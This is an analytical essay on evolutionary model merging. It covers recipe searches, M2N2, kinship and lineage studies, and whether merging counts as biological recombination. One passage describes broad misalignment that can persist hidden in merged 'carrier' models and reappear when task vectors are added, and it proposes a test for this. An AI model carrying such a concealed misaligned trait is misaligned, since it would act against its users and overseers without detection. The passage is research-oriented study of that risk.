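Testing merged models takes much more computation than creating them. A search with 1,000 candidates and 1,069 questions needs more than a million answers. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimate that such a search would take over a month on one Nvidia 4090, a consumer graphics card. They reduce the computation needed for scoring about 50-fold by testing each candidate on only 2% of the questions and estimating its results on the rest.

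Their estimate uses item response theory, a method for analysing school and university entrance tests:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β − α·γ)),

where γ lists the model's abilities, α describes how much the question depends on each ability, and β is the question's difficulty. The parents answer every question once, which gives their abilities. Mencattini and colleagues then assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents', so a few answers are enough to estimate the weights. Interference between the parents would break this assumption. They accept the risk because they want only merges that improve on the parents, and their estimates were more accurate than those of standard methods.

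Bayesian optimisation can also save time. It fits a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses that model to choose the next trial. Song and Zheng report that it can match evolutionary search with far fewer trials, particularly when the only settings are the parents' coefficients.

### A Japanese mathematics model

The best-known search for merging recipes comes from Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in January 2025. To build a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, they merged one Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, with two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. All three parent models were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B.

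The search used 1,069 GSM8K problems that the researchers had translated into Japanese, and the final test used 250 other problems. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The table also shows the average score on nine tests of general Japanese ability.

| Model | Weights | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 7 billion | 9.6% | 66.1 |
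| WizardMath (parent) | 7 billion | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 7 billion | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| DARE with TIES, default settings | 7 billion | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 7 billion | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Evolved mixture of weights | 7 billion | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Evolved order of layers | 10 billion | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Both methods | 10 billion | 55.2% | 66.2 |

The evolved mixture used DARE with TIES, so its gain of about 17 points over the same merge with default settings comes from the search. The method can give every layer its own settings, but this brought no notable improvement, so the reported model has only two settings per parent, a coefficient and the fraction of the parent's changes that DARE keeps.

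The three evolved coefficients were similar and summed to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. The search also kept a much larger fraction of the Japanese parent's changes than of the other parents' changes. Akiba and colleagues connect this to the Japanese parent's further pretraining on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, since DARE tends to work badly after such pretraining.

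The mathematics parents were capable at mathematics despite their low scores. WizardMath, for example, scores 83.2% on GSM8K in English. Akiba and colleagues examined the problems that only a merged model solved and found that a mathematics parent had sometimes reasoned correctly but in English, and had sometimes misunderstood the Japanese question. Much of the gain therefore came from making an existing skill usable in Japanese.

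Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems. The best fine-tuned parent scored 43.2%, and general Japanese ability usually fell. Selection therefore made better use of the problems than fine-tuning a single parent did. Fine-tuning a merged model would have been a closer comparison, because a merged model already combines the parents' skills.

The evolved mixture also beat the Japanese parent by 4.4 points on nine tests of general Japanese, but one of these is a mathematics test, and without it the lead is 2.5 points. Most of the remaining gain came from two question-answering tests, while the score on a logical inference test fell from 72.1 to 65.7.

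The second method leaves the weights of each layer unchanged and evolves the route that a signal takes through the layers. With two parents of 32 layers each, the program lines up three copies of all 64 layers and switches each of the 192 positions on or off. This allows 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, routes. Because a layer may receive input from a layer that did not precede it in its parent model, the search also evolves multipliers that rescale the signal between layers. Removing these multipliers from the finished model reduced its performance by more than 20%.

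Changing which layers a model uses can improve it even without combining it with another model. In a test with 13-billion-weight parents, the evolved route skipped one layer of the mathematics model. Removing only that layer from the mathematics model raised its score from 8% to 10%. The full route scored 23.2%, so its other changes accounted for more of the gain.

The advantage of using both methods is uncertain, because the difference between 52.0% and 55.2% is eight problems out of 250, and Akiba and colleagues tried all combinations of parents for the rerouted models and reported the best scores. The choice of parents also matters. Adding eight irrelevant models, including a German model and a biomedical one, lowered the score of a slightly modified weight search from 50.0% to 40.8%.

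Sakana AI (2024), the Tokyo company where Akiba and colleagues did this work, also describes using evolutionary search to merge the Japanese model with one that answers questions about images. When asked the colour of a traffic light's "go" signal, the merged model answered "blue", as Japanese speakers do.

### Competition and choice of partners

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduced M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), which evolves a population of models rather than recipes for merging them. M2N2 keeps an archive of 15 or 20 models, repeatedly merges two of them by SLERP, and adds the offspring if it does better than the worst model in the archive.

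Each merge uses a random split point in the list of weights. If the first parent's share is 0.9 before the split, it is 0.1 after it, so the first parent contributes most to the offspring's early weights and the second contributes most to the later ones. Offspring can become parents, so split points accumulate over the generations, and the boundaries between the parents' contributions evolve instead of following fixed layers.

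To keep the archive diverse, M2N2 makes the models compete for test examples:

fitness = sum over examples of (capacity × model's score ÷ total score of all models in the archive).

For right-or-wrong questions, the capacity is 1, so the models that solve a question split one point equally. If ten models solve it, each earns a tenth of a point. A model with a low total score can still survive by solving questions that the others cannot, because it earns the whole point for each one.

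The program picks the first parent by its fitness and the second by how well it complements the first:

attraction of B for A = sum over examples of (capacity ÷ total score) × max(B's score − A's score, 0).

Suppose A solves the first two questions, B solves the same two, and C solves only the third. B scores higher than C, but its attraction for A is zero, so the program would pair A with C.

Abrantes and colleagues tested M2N2 on WizardMath and AgentEvol, two descendants of Llama 2 7B. AgentEvol specialises in agent tasks. WebShop is a simulated online shop where a model has to find and buy the right product. All the merging methods in the table used SLERP and 1,000 evaluations. The merged models' scores are averages of three runs.

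| Model or method | GSM8K | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (parent) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol (parent) | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Recipe search, one share per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The merged model lost nearly half of its mathematics parent's score, although Abrantes and colleagues describe the merge as combining the two skills. If AgentEvol's 6.3 is the floor, the merged model retained about 50% of the mathematics skill and 98% of the shopping skill.

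The choice of examples may have contributed to this loss. Akiba and colleagues avoided the GSM8K training problems because public mathematics models had already trained on them. M2N2's search used 1,319 of those problems. A merged model could score well on them partly from memory, in which case the search would be less likely to preserve the ability to solve new ones.

Removing split points lowered the average by 2.3 points, while removing attraction lowered it by only 0.45, less than the spread between runs. Abrantes and colleagues write that both played a crucial role, but the evidence is somewhat better for split points. Attraction had a clearer benefit in a smaller experiment, which merged two classifiers that had each learned half of the handwritten digits.

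The image experiment shows that a trait can survive without selection. Abrantes and colleagues merged a Japanese image generator, JSDXL, with three models trained mainly on English prompts, including the original SDXL. Selection used only Japanese captions, yet the merged model also followed English prompts. They generated images from 100 Japanese captions and their English translations, then scored the similarity within each pair. The merged model averaged 0.787, against 0.701 for JSDXL and less than 0.6 for the others.

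This fits the earlier finding that merging tends to preserve what parents share. All four models descend from SDXL, and three of them worked best in English. The merged model used an unchanged copy of JSDXL's text encoder, which processes the prompt, so the search could not have damaged the encoder's ability to process English. It could still have damaged the image generator's ability to use the encoder's output.

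Abrantes and colleagues also suggest that models evolving together would tend to remain mergeable, because a model that drifted too far from the rest would produce no working offspring and its line would die out. They add that if the program also chose partners by compatibility, the population might divide into species, with models able to merge within their own species but not with others.

Nobody has tested these ideas. The experiments with language and image models could not test them, because they used no mutation or further training, and every offspring was a mixture of the same few starting models. A proper test would fine-tune the models separately between rounds of merging and measure the loss barriers between them over many generations.

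### What repeated blending costs

Selection can act only on differences between models, and averaging reduces them. Suppose a particular weight is 1.00 in half the models of a large population and 1.40 in the other half. The mean is 1.20, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.2² = 0.04. If a program averages random pairs of models, the weight will be 1.00 in a quarter of the offspring, 1.20 in half and 1.40 in a quarter. The mean is still 1.20, but the variance has halved to 0.02.

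The same thing happens with any starting values. If X and Y are the weights of two unrelated parents from a population with variance V, then

variance of ½X + ½Y = ¼V + ¼V = ½V.

Each generation halves the variance, so after five generations 1/32 of it remains. By then the typical distance from the mean, the square root of the variance, has shrunk to about 18% of its original size. If the offspring instead copied each weight from one parent chosen at random, half would still have 1.00 and half 1.40, and the variance would stay at 0.04.

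Fleeming Jenkin's *The Origin of Species*, an 1867 review of Darwin's book of that name, questioned whether one individual's sudden, useful variation could change a whole species. In the standard account, given in *3 Great Stuart Street, Edinburgh EH3 6AP*, a page on a place connected with Jenkin, interbreeding with ordinary individuals would soon swamp the variation if offspring blended their parents' traits. Some historians argue that later writers read the emphasis on blending into Jenkin's text. Modern genetics removed the problem of blending by showing that alleles are passed on whole.

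The swamping argument applies directly to averaged weights. If one model has a useful weight of 1.40 and all the others have 1.00, its offspring has 1.20, its grandchild 1.10, and after five generations the advantage of 0.40 has shrunk to 0.0125. Selection can favour descendants that carry the change, but it has to work faster than averaging dilutes the advantage.

If blending removes half of the variance V each generation, mutation, fine-tuning or new models must add ½V each time to keep it constant. This is hard in large models because, as Abrantes and colleagues note, random mutations do not work well in them.

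Unequal shares also slow the loss. If one parent's share is s, the offspring's variance is (s² + (1 − s)²)V, which is 0.82V when s is 0.9. If a program draws s uniformly between 0 and 1, on average two thirds of the variance remains after each generation, and about 13% after five. Keeping good parents in the pool alongside their offspring, as M2N2 does, also helps preserve variance.

Recipe searches avoid the problem because they always return to the original parents. Even in repeated merging, the loss of variance in the weights does not translate directly into a loss of variety in skills. But in M2N2's smallest experiment, which evolved digit classifiers from random weights, an ordinary genetic algorithm had much the same problem. With crossover, it improved faster at first, but its population became too uniform and it settled on worse solutions than it did without crossover.

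### Merging relatives and outsiders

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in merged language models. They define the kinship of two models as the similarity of their task vectors, usually measured by correlation. Kinship is close to 1 if the models have changed in nearly the same way since their common base, and close to 0 if their changes are unrelated.

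YamshadowExperiment28-7B, a highly ranked model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, is the product of 14 successive merges by hobbyists. The average score on six tests rose from 73.6 after the first merge to 76.6 after the ninth, and the last five merges added only 0.3. From the ninth merge on, the parents' kinship was at least 0.93.

In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues started with three fine-tunes of Mistral 7B that specialised in mathematics, instruction following and conversation. In their basic procedure, they merged every pair of the three best models so far, then repeated the process. They scored each model by its average on GSM8K, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and Winogrande (a test of common sense).

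The best original model scored 66.28, and the best merge reached 68.72 in the second generation. Two more generations brought no improvement, as the kinship between the parents was by then 0.93 to 0.98. A simple calculation shows why such merges change so little. If two task vectors have the same length L and a similarity of c, their average lies at a distance of

L × √((1 − c) ÷ 2)

from each parent. That is 0.16L when c is 0.95 and 0.62L when c is 0.24.

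Hu and colleagues then changed the procedure so that each generation also merged the best model with a distantly related one. This produced a merge with a kinship of 0.24 that scored 69.06, and further merging reached 69.13. A procedure that merged random pairs peaked at 68.55.

The outsider therefore added only 0.34 points, and the change was more a trade-off than a general improvement. Compared with the earlier best model, the new one gained 6.0 points on TruthfulQA and lost 5.1 on GSM8K. The new procedure also made 19 merged models, against 11 for the basic one, which gave it more chances of a lucky high score. This matters especially because Hu and colleagues selected the models and reported their results on the same three tests. In two further experiments, with different tasks and a different base model, the new procedure also scored higher, by 1.1 and 0.2 points.

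Their broader evidence that kinship predicts the success of a merge is weak. They measured success as the merged model's score minus the average of its parents' scores. Closer relatives tended to gain less, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.50 in size across three measures of kinship, but none was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Kinship correlated more strongly with the size of the change, whether good or bad, at 0.59 to 0.67.

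Hu and colleagues list 37 community merges as the basis for this analysis, but the correlations and their significance levels match the 14 merges in the ancestry of the Yamshadow model. Each of those merges used the result of an earlier merge, so they are not independent. Kinship rose along the lineage while the room for improvement shrank, so the correlation would appear even if kinship had no effect of its own.

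### Information from test scores

Evolutionary merging depends on data, even though it uses no gradients and developers often describe it as training-free. Someone has to choose the test questions, and the scores determine which models survive. This raises the question of how much information about the test can end up in a merged model through selection.

If a developer makes 1,024 merged models without looking at the test and then picks the one with the best score, the choice can pass on at most 10 bits of information about the test, because 10 bits are enough to pick one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options. That is far too little to store the answers to 1,069 questions.

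A search over many generations can pass on more information about the test, because each round of scores influences the next round of recipes. A score on 1,069 questions can take 1,070 values, or about 10 bits, so 1,000 scores could contain up to about 10,000 bits. However, Akiba and colleagues' final mixture depends on only six evolved numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold at most 96 bits about the test if the parents and random seed are fixed. Their evolved layer order has 192 switches as well as multipliers, so it has much more room to fit the test.

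A few bits can still have a large effect if the parents already have the necessary skills. For example, they can be enough to select a recipe whose merged model answers in Japanese instead of English. Selection does not need to teach the model mathematics, because the parents already learned it through gradient-based training on a great deal of data.

Picking the best of many merged models, even once, tends to inflate the winner's score. Suppose 1,000 merged models each have a true accuracy of 50% and make independent errors. On a test of 1,069 questions, the best would score about 55% by luck. On 100 questions, as in one of Minut and colleagues' searches, it would score about 66%. The real effect is smaller because merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes, but finding out how much of the winning score is luck requires testing the winner on new questions. Akiba and colleagues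 chose their evolved mixture on one set of questions and, according to Sakana AI, then tested it once on another.

Other researchers have not separated selection from testing so clearly. *MeGA* (Yun, 2024) used a genetic algorithm to merge pairs of image classifiers trained from different random weights, which plain averaging fails to merge. One merged network scored 82.2% on CIFAR-10, against 80.9% and 79.3% for its parents. Yun describes selecting on a separate validation set, but the graph of fitness over the generations is labelled "test accuracy" and ends at 82.24%, the same as the final result. If the search did select on the test images, part of the gain could be due to chance.

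Yun's result also does not prove that the two networks' skills were combined. The starting population included mixtures with random shares, so some would have been close to one parent. The best model in the first generation scored 80.4%, slightly less than the better parent, as a slightly altered copy of that parent might. The final shares would show whether the second parent contributed much.

Public leaderboards create the same problem on a larger scale, because many people select their models on the same tests. Akiba and colleagues discuss Automerger, a program that picks two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, merges them and publishes the result. They predict that its successive merges will overfit the leaderboard's tests, but did not measure this. One could test each generation on new questions of the same kind to see whether the improvement persists.

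### The Darwin Family

*Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong et al., 2026) applies evolutionary merging to much stronger models. Its main example, Darwin-27B-Opus, scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and ranked sixth of 1,252 models on that test in April 2026. The model's parents are Qwen3.5-27B and a version of it fine-tuned on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6.

The recipe has 14 numbers. They include separate shares for different kinds of tensors, shares for six blocks of layers, and the fractions of changes that DARE keeps. Kim and colleagues combine this with a diagnostic that estimates how important each tensor is in each parent, using statistics of the weights and the models' responses to 123 prompts. The second parent's share of each tensor is

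share = τ × (share from the diagnostic) + (1 − τ) × (share from the recipe),

where the search also chooses τ. For the 27B model, it settled on 0.556. A first phase screens recipes with a cheap substitute for the real score, and a second phase builds and tests the most promising models.

| Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (parent) | 85.5% |
| Fine-tuned version (parent) | 86.2% |
| Plain average | 86.1% |
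| Recipe only (τ = 0) | 84.4% |
| Diagnostic only (τ = 1) | 85.6% |
| Full method | 86.9% |

The gain is 0.7 points over the better parent and 0.8 over the plain average. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so one question is worth about half a point. Kim and colleagues averaged 30 runs, which removes most of the randomness in the model's answers but not the effect of having so few questions. They don't name a separate set of questions for choosing the winner. If they chose it by its GPQA score, selection alone could explain a gain this small.

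Evolutionary search contributed little to the high score. Both parents already scored about as high, and the fine-tuned parent already had half of the merge's 1.4-point gain over Qwen3.5-27B from ordinary training. The merge gained more on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scoring 77.9% against 74.0% for the better parent and 75.0% for the plain average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned parent.

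Kim and colleagues use the results for different values of τ to argue that the diagnostic is a main source of the improvement. But they held the other 13 numbers constant, and the search had chosen those numbers to work with τ at 0.556. Changing one setting of a jointly tuned recipe usually makes it worse. A fair control would be to run a new search without the diagnostic, with the same number of trials, and test the best recipe from each search on questions that neither search had used.

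They also report that the evolved recipes for all three model sizes take most of the attention tensors from the first parent and most of the feed-forward tensors from the second. The DeepSeek Chimera is split similarly, since all its routed experts, which are feed-forward blocks, come from R1. The pattern may be a real regularity, but the diagnostic also set the starting recipes. The final recipes may have stayed close to these because mutations were small, with a standard deviation of 0.01 that shrank by 5% each generation.

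Some Darwin models are second- or third-generation merges, which Kim and colleagues present as evidence that gains can accumulate. The second-generation Darwin-4B-David scores 85.0% on GPQA Diamond, but with a majority vote over eight answers, which usually raises a score. The third-generation Darwin-4B-Genesis, which merges Darwin-4B-David with a model of a different architecture, scores about 60%. To show that gains accumulate, Kim and colleagues would need to test every generation in the same way and compare the results with those of an equally long search from the original parents.

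## Whether merging counts as recombination in the evolutionary sense

In a search like M2N2, merged models that score well become the parents of further merged models, which looks much like evolution. Calling this Darwinian recombination implies both that the models form a population evolving by natural selection and that merging recombines what they inherit. These claims need separate arguments because selection and recombination can each occur without the other. Bacteria that reproduce only by dividing evolve without recombination, and recombination does not produce adaptation unless there is also selection.

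### Conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations, so fitness is heritable.

None of this requires genes, or even organisms. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve whether its inheritance was Mendelian or cultural. He also described a test-tube experiment in which mutant RNA molecules that copied themselves faster when raw materials were scarce took over the mixture.

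*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) argues that the third principle is stricter than it needs to be. It is enough that offspring inherit a trait that affected their parents' reproduction. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has.

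For Godfrey-Smith, parents and offspring also need only be more alike than randomly chosen individuals from different generations. He rejects several restrictions that could have excluded AI models: variation can be directed as well as random, people can do the selecting, and offspring can have more than one parent. In a later book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he describes Darwinian populations as ranging from paradigm cases to marginal ones, depending on factors such as how reliably offspring inherit traits, how much variation there is, and whether reproductive success depends on an individual's own features or on its circumstances.

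### The argument for Darwinian recombination

The case for merging can be put in four premises:

1. The models available as parents differ from each other.
2. A merged model resembles its parents because the merge copied their weights.
3. Merging makes combinations that no parent had.
4. Some models become parents more often than others because of their traits.

The usual conditions for natural selection are variation, resemblance between parents and offspring, and unequal reproduction. If models meet these conditions and merging produces new combinations of what they inherit, then models evolve by natural selection and merging is a form of recombination.

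The parents of a merged model differ, but only within limits. Merging models that were pretrained separately usually gives a broken model, and merging near-identical ones gives little more than another copy. Species boundaries also limit which organisms can mate, so this limit only narrows the population to the descendants of one base model.

### Resemblance and hidden traits

Copying the parents' weights exactly does not guarantee that a merged model will behave like them, as failed merges of separately trained networks show. Copying is not necessary either, because distillation can pass on behaviour without it.

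Natural selection does not require offspring to always inherit their parents' behaviour, and neither genes nor merging guarantees that they will. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, merged models inherit a trait if they resemble their own parents in that trait more than they resemble other models of the parents' generation. The comparison should use models from the same base model, because otherwise abilities shared by all of that base's descendants would count as evidence of inheritance from the parents. Many trained skills probably pass this test, since merges of specialist models usually keep much of what fine-tuning added.

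Broad misalignment, a harder case, largely survives when both parents have it but almost disappears in an equal merge with a benign model. This resembles a recessive trait, which appears only if both parents pass on the allele for it. A carrier of one allele looks normal but can pass it on whole, so each offspring of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the trait.

Averaging works differently. Suppose misalignment comes from a component c of the task vector, and two merged models each have ½c, too little to show. Averaging these two "carriers" gives

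½(½c) + ½(½c) = ½c,

so the trait stays hidden in all their descendants, provided that they merge only with other carriers and always by averaging. Adding the two task vectors in full would restore c. A developer could test this by merging two such models both ways and checking whether the misalignment returns only after addition.

### Mixtures, reassortment and the number of parents

Crossing over normally leaves each allele intact, whereas averaging blends the parents' weights. If recombination means rearranging intact units, plain averaging is not recombination.

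Copying whole tensors from different parents fits the definition better. It closely resembles reassortment in influenza viruses, whose genome has eight separate segments. When two strains infect the same cell, new viruses can contain segments from both, with 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, including the two original strains. The DeepSeek Chimera is a reassortment of one parent's routed experts and the other's remaining tensors, although its developers chose the combination deliberately.

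A defender of averaging could reply that traits matter more than individual weights. Human height depends on thousands of genetic variants, each inherited whole, yet children's heights tend to fall between those of their parents. Likewise, a merged model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese has a new combination of skills, even if all its weights are averages of its parents' weights.

This reply shows that averaging can combine traits, but recombination can also separate them. Alleles from two grandparents can come together in a parent and separate in the grandchildren. Averaging does not preserve the parents' weights as intact units that could later be separated.

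A merge can have twelve parents, or take 98% of its weights from one and 2% from another. This is a weaker objection to calling it recombination, because biologists use the term for more than sexual reproduction, which normally involves two parents with roughly equal contributions. They also use it when some bacteria take up stray DNA from several donors over their lifetimes and replace short stretches of their own with it.

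Subtracting a task vector has no such parallel, because organisms do not inherit the opposite of a parent's allele.

Unequal shares also make reproductive success harder to measure. A model with a 2% share in each of ten merges has ten offspring but contributes only a fifth of a model in total, less than a model with a 50% share in a single merge. For weighted averages, adding up a parent's shares therefore measures its reproductive success better than counting its offspring.

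### Selection by people and programs

People usually choose which models to merge, as breeders choose which animals to mate, but this does not rule out Darwinian evolution. Godfrey-Smith argues that biology has no important theoretical division between natural and artificial selection, and notes that preference and choice play a large part in many cases of natural selection, even without human involvement.

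It is harder to show that models become parents because of their traits. A developer may choose a model because it came from a famous company, has a convenient licence or is new. Automerger provides clearer evidence because it draws parents at random from the top 20 models on a leaderboard. A model's eligibility therefore depends on its test score, although high scores can partly reflect luck. For merges that people make by hand, one could test whether higher-scoring models become parents more often than lower-scoring ones with similar release dates and download counts.

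Choosing the best of many merged models is not enough for natural selection. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which disease kills more individuals of one type than of another but nobody reproduces, and concludes that such culling can be part of natural selection but is not sufficient for it. Similarly, in the search for a Japanese mathematics model, the merged models compete but none becomes a parent. Only the merging recipes evolve, and the program draws each new batch of them at random around a weighted average of the best earlier ones, without crossing individual pairs. In M2N2 and in hobbyists' chains of merges, the models themselves reproduce.

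The timing of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, every individual splits into two, but one type takes a day and the other takes two. After ten days, an individual of the faster type has 1,024 descendants and one of the slower type has 32. Similarly, a model that people merge in the week of its release could leave more descendants than one with the same number of direct offspring spread over a year.

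### What recombination does for a population

Biologists have proposed several advantages of recombination. One is the Fisher-Muller argument, named after Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller. If two useful mutations arise in different asexual lineages, the lineages compete, and one mutation may be lost. A lineage with one of the mutations can gain the other only if it arises again in that lineage. Recombination can bring the two together in a single generation. It can also separate a useful mutation from a harmful one in the same individual.

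Muller's ratchet concerns the build-up of harmful mutations in asexual populations. In a standard model, the expected number of individuals without any harmful mutations is

N × e^(−U/s),

where N is the size of the population, U is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring, and s is the fraction by which each one reduces reproduction. With N = 10,000, U = 1 and s = 0.1, the expected number is about 0.45. Such a small group soon disappears by chance. Without recombination, only a rare reverse mutation can restore it, so the ratchet has turned one notch. With recombination, two parents that have different harmful mutations can produce offspring with neither.

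To compare these effects with merging, suppose a useful mutation adds 10 points to an organism's performance and a harmful one subtracts 6. Each organism has a single set of genes and inherits each mutation independently. For merging, suppose each mutation is a change to the weights whose effect is proportional to its size.

| Parents' mutations | Parents' scores | Four equally likely recombinant offspring | Average of the parents | Addition with λ = 1 |
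|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different useful mutation in each | +10, +10 | +20, +10, +10, 0 | +10 | +20 |
| A useful and a harmful one in the first parent, none in the second | +4, 0 | +10, +4, 0, −6 | +2 | +4 |
| A different harmful mutation in each | −6, −6 | 0, −6, −6, −12 | −6 | −12 |

In every row, averaging gives the mean score of the recombinant offspring but not the spread in their scores. Recombination doesn't improve the average offspring here either, but it helps by producing some that are much better than their parents, and selection can favour those. A merge with fixed settings produces the same offspring however often a developer repeats it, and repeated blending also removes variation from the population.

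Adding the parents' weight changes combines useful changes more reliably than sexual recombination does. With ten independent useful mutations, five in each parent, only one in 1,024 recombinant offspring would inherit all ten, whereas addition would combine them all. But addition also combines the parents' harmful changes.

Trying different recipes produces some of the missing variety, but it does not easily separate a useful change from a harmful one in the same parent, because changing that parent's coefficient scales both. A rule such as TIES can separate them if the harmful change is small enough to discard, and copying whole tensors can separate them if they lie in different tensors. In real networks, the effect of a change is also not always proportional to its size, so averaging may reduce damage faster than benefit. This seems to have happened when merges of mostly inferior fine-tunes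 beat their base model.

Even copying each weight whole from a randomly chosen parent would not reproduce the variety in the table if a trait depends on many weights. Suppose one parent has a skill that needs changes to k weights, and the other parent has none of them. On average, an offspring inherits half of the changes, with a standard deviation of

50% ÷ √k.

That is 25 percentage points for four weights, 5 points for 100, and 0.05 points for a million. With a million weights, nearly every offspring would get almost exactly half of the changes. Half might also be too few, as it was when Zhou and Rodolà deleted a random half of the changes in their misaligned adapters.

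A search that copies whole layers or tensors therefore gives selection more variety to act on than one that shuffles single weights, because it moves large blocks of weights that work together. The blocks must also work with the weights around them in the merged model. Of the methods developers use now, this kind of search comes closest to biological recombination in both mechanism and effects. Plain averaging is better described as blending inheritance from several parents.

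Muller's ratchet is a minor problem for AI models as long as developers keep old checkpoints. If a line of fine-tunes accumulates damage, developers can return to an undamaged ancestor, which no organism can do. The problem would become serious only if developers lost the old files or built each generation solely from the previous one.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for inheritance among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using developers' records of which models derived from others. In place of DNA, they compared the models' metadata, such as licence, task and language, and the descriptions on their web pages. Their results therefore concern how people label and describe models, not what the weights contain or how the models behave.

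Models in the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs did. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more like each other than like their parent. Random mutation alone would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose every child of a model differs from it by a shared change of size d and an independent random change with variance σ². The expected squared distances are

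parent to child: d² + σ²

sibling to sibling: 2σ².

Without a shared change, siblings would be twice as far apart as parent and child by this measure. Siblings are closer together than parent and child only if d² is greater than σ². Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are fast and directed. Part of the shared change may come from developers' fine-tuning software, since the descriptions of about 30% of derived models include phrases such as "automatically generated". Parents' descriptions were also about twice as long as their children's.

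Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child model pairs, often from restrictive to permissive. For example, models derived from Google's Gemma often had the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, although Gemma's terms require developers to pass on the original agreement. Developers copy or replace the licence, which is not stored in the weights. Passing on a licence may be cultural inheritance of the sort that Lewontin allowed, but it is not evidence of what models inherit through their weights.

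The family trees show that some models have far more descendants than others. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Of its 18 children, 13 were quantized versions and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children, and the records do not show whether they had them because of their traits.

Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of inheritance so that every model would have at most one parent. They compare merging to sexual reproduction and report that it was considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model. They expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could become connected in a single family. Their study provides little evidence about whether merged models resemble their parents. Researchers could use the same records to find out, by testing merged models, their parents and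 other fine-tunes of the same base on the same tasks.

### Recovering ancestry from weights

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) reported that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry. They developed a method to recover it from the weights.

The method measures the distances between models' weights. In one family of 21 models, they had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models in the family tree. To decide which of two close relatives came first, the method uses kurtosis, a statistic that is higher when a set of numbers contains more extreme values. The kurtosis of the weights generally rose during pretraining and fell during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have a lower value than its parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that connects the models with the smallest total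 distance, adding a penalty for links that seem to run from child to parent.

Horwitz and colleagues define the tree so that every model except the root has exactly one parent, so a model merged from two parents does not fit. If the parents have perpendicular task vectors, each of length L, the average of the two models is 0.71L from each parent and from the base model. By distance alone, any of the three could be the parent, but the algorithm has to choose one. Kurtosis may not help it choose, because merging is not a further stage of training. Biologists have a similar problem with hybrids and often draw networks instead of trees.

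If all the candidate parents are available, a simple merge should be easier to trace than a fine-tune. Its weights satisfy

merged − W₀ = λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ

at millions of positions, with only n unknown coefficients. A standard least-squares calculation could find them and would leave almost no error apart from rounding, as long as the task vectors are not combinations of one another. Models that had no part in the merge would get coefficients near zero. A missing parent would usually leave a larger error, and so would TIES or DARE, because they treat each weight separately.

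### New variation from training and editing

Recombination rearranges existing variation, so it depends on a supply of new variation, which comes from mutation in organisms and mostly from training in AI models. Training is directed, because each step changes the weights in a way that should reduce the error. Godfrey-Smith accepts directed variation but adds that selection may then explain less of the outcome. This seems true of merging, because a model specialized in mathematics gets its ability from training, while selection among merges determines how much of that ability is kept and what it is combined with.

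In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that language models could also supply variation by editing weights directly. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimise neural networks by reasoning about their weights.

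The gain came from making the small model less likely to repeat itself until it ran out of space. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the edit reduced the share of MATH-500 answers with this fault from 93% to 33%. Maier notes that the edit removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability. The same approach barely helped another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops.

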